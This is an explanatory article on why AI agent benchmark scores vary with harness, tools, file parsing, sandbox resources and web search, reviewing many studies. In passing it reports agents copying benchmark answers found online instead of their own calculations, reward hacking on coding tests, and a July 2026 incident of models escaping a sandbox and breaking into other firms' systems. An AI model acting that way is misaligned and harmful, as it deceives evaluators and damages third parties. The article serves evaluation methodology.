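Two systems may be able to do the same things and still have tools of different kinds. A *typed tool* does one specific job and takes inputs in a fixed format, such as a function that sends a message to a named colleague. A shell can do the same job, and many others, with commands the model writes itself. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, a study led from Microsoft, compared five arrangements using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used two benchmarks of office work: TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. (Bash is a common shell.)

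| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools, called one at a time | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Typed tools, called from a program | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell and tools the agent writes and keeps | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

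*Average scores in per cent, with credit for partly completed tasks, from Mak and colleagues.*

Agents with only a shell scored higher than agents with typed tools, by 21.8 and 24.5 points on TheAgentCompany and by 4.8 and 7.4 points on APEX-Agents. They also used fewer tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. The shell could run any code the environment allowed, while the typed tools for TheAgentCompany were limited to 60 that the researchers had written. Some of the gap on TheAgentCompany may therefore reflect tasks that those tools covered poorly.

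The first two rows test form better because both use the same list of typed tools. In one, the model calls each tool separately, and in the other, it writes a short program that calls several. That change moved the score by 8.0 points for Opus on TheAgentCompany and by 2 points or less in the other three cases. The 8-point difference is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about 6 points. Adding typed tools to the shell didn't detectably help either. For Opus on TheAgentCompany, it raised token use from 264,000 to 569,000 per task, and the score was slightly lower.

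Even if a firm spends months writing specialised tools for its agent, that agent could score lower than a general one with a shell running on the same model. Mak and colleagues still see a use for a fixed list of tools where security rules forbid arbitrary code.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave the model exactly the same abilities through MCP tools as through commands. They wrote one list of possible actions for each of three simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Their software generated both a set of MCP tools and a set of commands from each list. The same program checked and carried out each action, whichever form the model used. The commands covered only the listed actions, so they didn't give the model the extra freedom of a real shell.

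Scores still differed, but neither form was consistently better. Across all 18 combinations of six models and three environments, commands scored higher in ten and MCP in eight, with a median difference of about 4 points. By far the largest gap was 36.6 points, on ALFWorld, where Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands. On WebShop, the same model did better with MCP, scoring 64.4% compared with 59.5% with commands. DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored higher than the other models in most of these tests, and its scores with MCP and commands never differed by more than 4 points.

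Part of the effect comes from how the model has to write its request. A model may choose the right action but write it in a form the software can't read. Shi and colleagues tried to correct this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an action first and then, if the request failed, rewrite the request without changing the action. Scores rose in all six tests, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. Some failures that look like poor decisions are therefore formatting errors, which a different harness might prevent.

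The researchers also paired 2,004 runs, matching those that used MCP with those that used commands, and found that 94.3% of the pairs diverged at some point, usually near the start. That figure probably overstates the effect of the interface, because two runs with identical tools can also diverge.

Token use in the GitHub experiment was just as inconsistent. In the 13 cases where the same model and harness completed the task with both MCP and the command line, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens. One possible reason is that harnesses present the same MCP tools differently. Claude Code sends the model 74 tool descriptions with every request, including all 44 from GitHub. Another harness, Hermes, sends seven and lets the model look up the rest as needed. Hermes used about a third as many tokens in its MCP runs as the other harnesses did, but it differs from them in other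 ways too. Saying that a model was connected to GitHub through MCP therefore doesn't fully describe what it was given.

### When the agent can look up the answers

Web search threatens the validity of a comparison more than any other common tool. Most benchmarks are public, so a system that can search may find the test questions with their answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often this happened. They tested three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They logged the pages the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any of those pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

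On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent found such a copy for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In some cases the agent's working shows what it did after finding the copy. One agent calculated an answer, found a different one in the dataset, and gave the dataset's answer.

The flagged questions might simply be easier, so higher accuracy on them would not by itself prove that the copies helped. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The effect on the whole benchmark is roughly the share of questions affected multiplied by the gain on those questions. If the 15% is in percentage points, that gives 0.034 × 15, or about half a point on Humanity's Last Exam. A difference this small can change the order of two nearly tied systems, but it can't explain a ten-point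 lead.

That estimate covers only one site. When the team let the agents search only pages dated before each benchmark's release, they scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than with unrestricted search, but still well above their scores with no search. The later pages evidently helped. Some may have contained leaked answers and others legitimate new information, but this test can't separate the two effects.

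*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond Hugging Face. It tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and scientific questions, and the researchers could inspect every search and page visit the agent made. (Yongjie Wang, the lead author, is not one of the Wangs who wrote the earlier studies of chat products.) The researchers distinguished search results that pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and its answer. Another model judged whether a page revealed the answer.

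| Benchmark | Questions where the agent opened a page with the answer, % | Score without search, % | Score with search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |

*Results for Tongyi Deep Research, with the first column calculated from the counts in the paper.*

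Each leaked answer can correct at most one wrong answer, so the first column is the most that the detected leaks could have added to the score. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, and leaks could account for less than one of those points. On MedMCQA, the agent opened a page with the answer for almost a quarter of the questions, so leaks could in principle account for the whole gain.

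The paper's main claim is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam questions. That figure appears to be the difference between the overall score (24.8%) and the score on questions where the search results did not point to a benchmark (20.8%). But the agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add no more than 2 points. The two groups contain different questions, so the rest of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the same method gives the opposite result, with a lower score on questions where benchmark sites turned up. Blocking the source and repeating the same questions, as the Scale AI team did, measures the effect better.

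Yongjie Wang and colleagues also gave 100 MedQA questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research. For 60 of them, it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. This could have raised the score only slightly, because the score was already 97% without search and rose to 99% with it. On a harder benchmark, the same behaviour could affect the score much more. The Scale AI team had found in 2025 that agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, but that finding covers only one site, and forums and exam-preparation sites also copy medical questions.

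### What blocking can and cannot fix

A developer who controls the search tool can block the sites that hold the answers. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on training and testing search agents, describes a fairly thorough way to do this. The search tool filters the agent's queries and the results, and the tool that opens pages blocks known benchmark sites and any address that contains a benchmark's name. Afterwards, software searches the record for suspicious requests, and a model checks whether the returned text closely matches the test question.

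Even a careful blocklist will be incomplete, because copies of a benchmark appear on new sites, and the Scale AI team found that people who repost datasets sometimes remove the marker text that would identify them. Anthropic corrected its published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, after better detection found 11 cases in which a multi-agent version had reached the answer in an unintended way. The company extended its blocklist and reran those problems. The system still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have understated how many problems the system could solve by the intended means.

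Blocking the web also doesn't remove answers already in the test environment, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that agents can find solutions without any internet search. A coding task built from an old bug may include the project's later history, which contains the fix, so Yang and colleagues deleted that history before each run. NIST also warns that when a benchmark uses real past events, the open web may describe how people solved the problem, even if nobody has posted the benchmark itself. A strong enough agent may also get around the block. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test with relaxed safety settings escaped their sandbox and broke into other companies' systems.

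That incident is one reason Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that nobody can certify in advance that a benchmark is free of this problem. Whether a system found the answers depends on the model, the harness and what was online that day, so testers have to check each run and report the result with the score. They don't accept a prompt telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it relies on the cooperation of the system under test. By that standard, the sentence the Stanford auditors gave Gemini was not a safeguard.

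Testers can rarely block specific websites in a chat product, because the provider controls the software that connects the model to the web. They may only be able to turn search off. Han and colleagues found in 2025 that they couldn't repeat their tests of Perplexity's agents with other providers, because even the APIs offered too few search filters. If a firm blocks benchmark sites for its own agent and then tests ChatGPT with ordinary search, only ChatGPT can look up the answers. If the firm instead turns off search only in ChatGPT, its own agent has the advantage. Using questions that have never been online avoids much of this problem, as long as the answers aren't easy to find in another source.

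### What a chat product shows of its tool use

A developer can log every request that a purpose-built agent makes. A chat product shows only part of this activity, usually as citations in the answer and sometimes as a display of steps such as searching or running code. Yongjie Wang and colleagues had this problem with the commercial research agents, which returned a final answer, a summary and a list of visited pages, but not the full search path.

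The visible part is still worth saving. A citation is good evidence that the system searched, and the tester can open the cited page and look for the test question and its answer. The team found the 60 cases with Gemini in essentially this way. If the display included the code ChatGPT ran on the fast-food spreadsheet, the tester could check whether it added up the right columns.

A tester can conclude less when a chat product shows only part of what it did. The product may read pages that it doesn't cite, and the snippets in a list of search results can give away an answer before the model opens any page. A cited page that contains the answer doesn't prove that the model needed it, since Gemini scored 97% without search. The displayed steps don't show which tools were available but never called, and they may not show a call that failed silently. If citations appear in 40 of 200 answers, the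 tester can report that the product searched on at least 40 questions, but not that it answered the other 160 from memory.

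## How do file handling and code sandboxes change the result?

If ChatGPT shows no code when it answers the fast-food question, it may have read only part of the spreadsheet. The software that passes an uploaded file to the model can prepare the file in several ways, and the same model may give a different answer with each.

### From the upload to the model

The simplest way to handle a file is to convert all of it to text and put that in the model's *context* with the question. The text has to fit in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The model receives every row, but without a code runner it must find the right figures and add them up itself.

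For larger files, many systems use *retrieval*. The software splits the text into passages and sends the model only the ones that best match the question.

Both methods depend on *parsing*, which converts a PDF or workbook into text. A parser can misread a scanned number, shift a column in a table or leave out a chart. The alternative is to keep the original file in a sandbox and let the model write code that opens it.

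Suppose the fast-food chain has 100 restaurants and its workbook has a row for each restaurant for each month of one year, 1,200 rows in all. If every row shows $40,000 of food sales, the correct total is $48 million. A retrieval system cuts the workbook into 24 passages of 50 rows and sends the model the five that best match "total food sales". The model adds up those 250 rows correctly and answers $10 million. A reader can't tell from the answer that 950 rows are missing. A few lines of code would read all 1,200 rows and get $48 million.

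Retrieval would work well for finding what one restaurant sold in March, because a single passage holds the answer. So even with the same model, an agent that uses code could beat a chat product that uses retrieval by a wide margin on totals but tie with it on look-ups.

### Three products and 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three products on the kind of document search that journalists do. They collected 300 documents about US attempts to ban TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They gave each product 10, 100 or all 300 documents and asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one court case with page numbers.

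Gemini 2.5 Pro held all 300 documents in its context, where they filled about 923,000 tokens of a 1-million-token window. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, used retrieval on documents in a "project", which groups files and chats. A project could hold only 100 documents when the team tested it in August 2025, so ChatGPT has no results for the full set. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about a user's own documents, also used retrieval but attached citations to its answers.

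| Product | Document handling | Responses | Responses with an unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Retrieval, up to 100 documents | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini | Everything in the context | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | Retrieval with citations | 15 | 2 (13%) |

*Results from Hagar and colleagues.*

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini given in its methods section. The table uses the counts from the methods section, which are probably right. Combined with the average number of errors per faulty response, they give 36 errors in all, which matches the paper's description of the five most serious errors as 14% of the total.

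Few of the errors were invented facts. More often, a product presented a senator's opinion as fact, or described an article as "written for a general audience" with no evidence in the text.

Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM did better because of its citations, but they acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the document handling. Retrieval alone can't explain the pattern, since ChatGPT and NotebookLM both used it and had very different error rates, while ChatGPT and Gemini handled the documents in opposite ways and had the same rate. The sample is also small. Gemini and NotebookLM differ by four responses out of 15, and a Fisher exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the difference could easily be chance. The team counted unsupported statements but not omissions, so the study can't show how often retrieval missed a relevant document.

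### The same agent with PDFs and with parsed text

A stronger test is to change the form of the file while keeping the model and harness the same. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) has 133 questions about an archive of US Treasury Bulletins that covers nearly a century and 89,000 pages, many of them scans. Three agents answered the questions from the original PDFs and from text that a parser had extracted, both with the whole archive and with only the pages each question required.

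| Model and harness | Whole archive, PDFs | Whole archive, parsed text | Right pages, PDFs | Right pages, parsed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Agent SDK | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini CLI | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly, from Opsahl-Ong and colleagues.*

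Parsed text raised every score and changed the ranking. With the whole archive as PDFs, the Claude agent was the clear winner, answering 16 more questions correctly than the GPT agent. With parsed text, it answered three fewer correctly than the GPT agent, a near tie. Parsed text also cut the average time per question from 13–31 minutes to 3–5 minutes.

The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 16.1%, matches the results for agents that already had the right pages. The same calculation for the whole archive gives about 44%. The gain is larger there because an agent that can't read a page properly also has trouble finding it.

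The result also depends on whether the model receives a PDF page directly or opens it with code. Opus 4.6 answered 36.1% of the questions when it received the right PDF pages in a single API request. As an agent, it could take many steps and run text-recognition software on the same pages, and it answered 60.9%. GPT-5.4 did about equally well both ways, with 57.1% in a single request and 54.9% as an agent.

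The team works at Databricks, a data company that sells the parser in these tests. In a separate comparison using one custom agent and three models, the average score was 50.4% with the Databricks parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with the commercial unstructured.io. The company has an interest in that result, but its choice of questions probably didn't favor its parser, because it excluded those that two earlier agents had both answered correctly from that parser's output. A bigger caveat is that the team removed the hidden text layer that many PDFs contain. PDFs with this layer would be easier to read, so the gain from parsing could be smaller.

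Parsing can also lose or distort information. The Databricks text left out charts and other figures, and the agents struggled with the 3% of questions that depended on them. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a converter that replaces figures with written descriptions. On 19 questions about a paper's figures, models did better with the converted text than with the PDF in four of six matched comparisons, and using the converted text was cheaper in all six. Models got two questions wrong only with the converted text, because the converter had described a figure incorrectly.

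Parsers can also drop whole pages. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of workplace document tasks, lost 31,300 of 764,550 PDF pages, about 4%, because its parser failed on them. Its questions don't draw on those pages, so the loss could not lower anyone's score. But if a firm writes its questions from the original PDFs and a chat product's parser drops the page with the answer, the product will probably fail the question however good its model is.

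Developers who use the API can give every model the same parsed text. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this for GDP.pdf, a benchmark of long professional documents, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Every model gets the full extracted text, and models that accept images also get pictures of the pages. The inputs still vary, because the company lowers the resolution of the pictures or combines several pages into one image when a provider's limits require it.

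### What code can do in the sandbox

When a system opens files with code, its score also depends on the software in the sandbox. In early runs of OfficeQA Pro, agents spent most of their time installing programs to read PDFs, and a question could take two to four hours. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues therefore installed those programs in advance. An agent in a sandbox without internet access could not have downloaded them.

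Artificial Analysis documents many such conditions for the sandbox in another of its tests, AA-Briefcase. The test gives agents office projects with thousands of source files. The sandbox includes Python, LibreOffice and text-recognition software but has no internet access. Commands can run for at most 20 minutes.

Each command in this sandbox also starts afresh. Saved files remain, but the working folder resets and any values in memory are lost. The custom agent in OfficeQA Pro had a Python session that kept its values between steps. An agent with such a session can load the sales workbook once, then calculate food, drinks and monthly totals in separate steps. In the AA-Briefcase sandbox, those steps would fail unless the agent reloaded the workbook each time.

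In AA-Briefcase, the agent must also submit its work by listing the location of every finished file in a final tool call. The graders ignore anything else, so an agent could build a perfect workbook and get no credit because it didn't list the file. Chat products have a similar problem if they can analyse a spreadsheet but can't return an edited copy, since some tasks ask for the file itself.

Time limits vary widely between tests. *WordInferBench* (2026), which tests edits to Word documents, allows ten minutes per task on a Windows machine with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. *Mind the Gap* (2026), an exam in office software, gives coding agents an hour. The Claude agent in OfficeQA Pro averaged 31 minutes per question on PDFs, so a ten-minute limit would have cut off many of its attempts.

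*Mind the Gap* also gives an idea of how much agents gain from running code, seeing the errors and trying again. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% in Codex and 36.2% in a single turn, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% in Claude Code and 36.6% in a single turn. The gap between the models grew from 0.4 points in a single turn to about 16 points in these harnesses. But the agents also had more tools and different instructions, so the gains can't all be attributed to the sandbox.

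Internet access affects some models far more than others. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, tested models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). To stop agents from looking up the fixes, Cursor blocked the web except for software downloads and removed the project histories. Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while Opus 4.6's fell by less than one percentage point.

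### How much memory changes a coding score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment that varied only the computing resources. It began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the public leaderboard. The benchmark recommends memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated these amounts as strict limits and shut down any sandbox that exceeded them, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

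The engineers then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from the strict limit to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points (p < 0.01).

Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed agents had not been on course to solve the task. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Each crash avoided can add at most one solved task, so more than half of that rise must have another cause. The engineers attribute the remainder to methods that need a lot of memory.

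One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data science packages, which works when the sandbox has plenty of memory. Under a strict limit, the sandbox runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The resource limit can therefore affect which model appears better.

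Extra memory raises scores less on tasks that need less memory. On SWE-bench, an older set of programming problems, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic saw scores move in the same direction for several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points on agentic coding benchmarks unless the resource settings are known and match.

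When a firm compares its agent with ChatGPT, differences in sandbox memory matter most for large jobs. Adding up a few thousand rows needs little memory in either system, but a job that loads hundreds of workbooks at once could crash in one sandbox and finish in the other.

Infrastructure issues can also remove problems from a test. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve.

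### Chat products beside an open harness

Artificial Analysis once rated several chat products on the same scale as the models behind them. Its GDPval-AA evaluation uses 220 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of realistic work from 44 occupations. One task is to create a daily task list for the staff of an electronics shop. Most answers are files, such as documents, slides or spreadsheets.

The models work in Stirrup, an open-source harness that the company designed after studying systems such as Claude Code. Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup* (2025) lists its built-in tools, which include web search, code execution and document handling. Judges then compare two systems' answers to the same task without knowing which system produced which. The company turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, like those in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a system that leads by d points should win this share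 of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, in an archived copy from 6 March 2026, includes four chat products whose models also appear in Stirrup:

| Chat product and model | Rating in the chat product | Rating in Stirrup | Stirrup's lead | Expected wins for Stirrup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro, Opus 4.5 | 1319 | 1400 | 81 | 61% |
| ChatGPT Plus, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1149 | 1235 | 86 | 62% |
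| Google AI Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 972 | 1201 | 229 | 79% |
| SuperGrok, Grok 4 | 882 | 988 | 106 | 65% |

*The last two columns are calculated from the ratings.*

All four models did better in Stirrup, and the margins of error do not overlap in any pair. Opus 4.5 in the Claude app had the same rating as the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Stirrup with reasoning off. Someone choosing a system for office work could have gained as much from a different harness as from a larger model.

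As in the Stanford audit, only the model names are known to match, and the amount of reasoning may differ too. The leaderboard entries give each product's plan, model and thinking mode, but not the test date or how the testers uploaded the files and collected the results. These details could matter a lot. If Gemini wrote a good schedule in the chat window when the task required a spreadsheet, a judge would probably have preferred an answer that included the file. That would count against the product, but it would be weak evidence of how well Gemini 3 Pro can plan a schedule.

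The size of the gap also depends on the date of the ratings. In a copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* from 3 June 2026, the chat products' ratings and margins of error are the same as in March, which suggests that the company had not tested them again. The other ratings had changed as new comparisons came in. Opus 4.5's rating in Stirrup had risen from 1400 to 1452, which increased its lead over the Claude app from 81 points to 133. Gemini 3 Pro's lead had shrunk from 229 points to 212.

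By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version with a different scale, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* no longer showed chat products. All four pairs involve models from 2025, and OpenAI has since added ChatGPT Work. The old ratings therefore can't show how today's chat products would compare with Stirrup.

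## How much of an agent's score comes from its harness?

All four chat products that Artificial Analysis rated did worse than the same models in Stirrup, but they differed from Stirrup in tools, file handling, sandbox and instructions all at once. Other researchers have kept the model the same and swapped the whole harness. They report differences ranging from undetectable to more than 30 points, and they disagree about whether the harness or the model usually matters more.

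The boldest claim comes from a May 2026 position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, which argues that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models are of similar ability. A model works only from the text that the harness puts in its context, so it can use earlier steps only if the harness includes them. When a tool fails, the model can recover only if the harness reports the failure in a form it can use. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but some are inevitable on a long task, and recovering from them depends on the harness. The claim doesn't cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is far stronger.

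### Splitting the variation in scores

To compare the two influences, Zhang and colleagues use *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. If several models each run in several harnesses, the variance of the scores has three parts:

variance of scores = model + harness + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' average scores over all harnesses, and the harness part is the variance of the harnesses' average scores over all models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises because a harness may help one model more than another.

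Suppose two models each process 100 sales workbooks in two harnesses, with these invented scores:

| | Plain harness | Careful harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| Average | 61 | 75 | 68 |

The models' averages are each 2 points from the overall average of 68, so the model contributes 2² = 4 to the variance in scores. The harnesses' averages are each 7 points away, so the harness contributes 7² = 49. If the two effects simply added up, model A would score 68 + 2 − 7 = 63 in the plain harness. It scores 60, and the other three scores are also 3 points off, so the interaction contributes 3² = 9. The total variance is 62, of which the harness accounts for 79%, the interaction for 15% and the model for 6%.

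The interaction also reverses the ranking. Model B leads by 2 points in the plain harness, and model A leads by 10 in the careful one.

The position paper's headline figure is a slightly different ratio. It divides the average variance across harnesses, with the model held fixed, by the average variance across models, with the harness held fixed. In the invented table, that is 58 divided by 13, or about 4.5. Both numbers include the interaction variance of 9, since 58 = 49 + 9 and 13 = 4 + 9.

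### The case for the harness

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness sent the model its full history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarised old steps, brought back the relevant ones, reported errors in a clear format and retried after temporary failures. The full harness also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

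| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

*Percentage of tasks solved, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The headline ratio was 7.8. Splitting the table into three parts as above attributes 88% to the harness, 9% to the interaction and 3% to the model. Judging from the logs, this may be because agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but used up their 50 steps or lost track of earlier findings. Before the agent submitted its work, the full harness caught failed edits and tests that had not really run.

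The design of the experiment favoured this result. The researchers chose three models with almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, from 44.6 to 45.4, and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Choosing such similar models almost guaranteed that the models' contribution would be small. The researchers say that the ratio is not universal, and that they judged the models "comparable" using leaderboard scores that themselves depend on harnesses.

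Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses gave nine chances for a ranking reversal, and six occurred. But three of the six depend on a half-point lead, or one success in 200 attempts.

The rest of their evidence comes from public leaderboards and other groups' reports. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the gap between the first and sixth leading models in SEAL, which scored 45.9% and 41.0%. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for coding and 34% in a general one. Grok 4 scored 58.6% in the same coding harness, while its developer, xAI, reported between 72% and 75% using its own harness.

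These gaps are large, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is observational. Different teams built the harnesses with different budgets, so nobody can tell which component caused the gaps. Developers also have a reason to publish a harness result when the gain is large, so published gains are a poor guide to the typical gain.

### The case against

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, then tested three openly available models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks in the new version. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a shell. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

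| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

*Percentage of tasks solved, from Dan and colleagues.*

Changing the harness made a difference of less than 2 points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling's scores with Pi and OpenCode differed by 7.5 points. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a single attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.4%. The other 65% was variation from one attempt to the next that none of these factors explained.

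The harness had a larger effect on token use for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

Scores also vary when testers rerun an unchanged system, so a gap between two harnesses has to be judged against that variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) made this comparison using seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, two runs of an unchanged system typically disagreed on 13% of tasks. Two runs in different harnesses also disagreed on 13%, while two runs with different models in the same harness disagreed on 26%.

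Each harness came first with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for first with the seventh. The harnesses' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of one another, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, its developer's own harness, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

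But a test of 45 tasks can miss a real difference. At the usual rate of disagreement, two runs differ on about six tasks. If one harness did better on all six, the probability of a result at least that lopsided arising by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If it did better on only five of the six, the result would not be significant. Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

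They therefore ran four of the models on 445 of the remaining tasks, enough to detect a gap of about 5 points 80% of the time. They could rule out a difference of more than 5 points for eight of the twelve pairs of harnesses they compared. The difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent averaged 0.2 points across the four models.

Even with 445 tasks, a single run could be misleading. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant, and someone with only that run would have reported it as a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

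The same model also completed the 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks in SpreadsheetBench Verified, which are closer to the work of our firm's agent. It scored between 87.0% and 88.8% in all six runs, two in each of three harnesses, and Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses.

They did find two larger effects, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the 445 tasks. In 34 attempts, the model's response reached the length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. With the same model on the larger set, the gap between those two harnesses was the 1.8 points mentioned above.

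Cost varied more between harnesses than scores did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But sending fewer tokens of instructions doesn't guarantee a lower total cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took more steps than the other harnesses and used the most tokens.

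### Why the studies disagree

The harness explains 88% of the variance in one study and 0.3% in another. Much of that gap arises because the two figures are shares of different variances. The 88% refers to variance in average scores, while the 0.3% refers to variance in single attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails.

In the invented table, the careful harness raises the average score from 61% to 75%, but the harness accounts for only 2.3% of the variance in single outcomes. With an overall success rate of p = 0.68, that variance is p(1 − p) = 0.2176, or 2,176 in squared percentage points, while the harness part is still 49. Nearly all the rest comes from differences in task difficulty and from luck, which mostly average out when we compare scores over many tasks.

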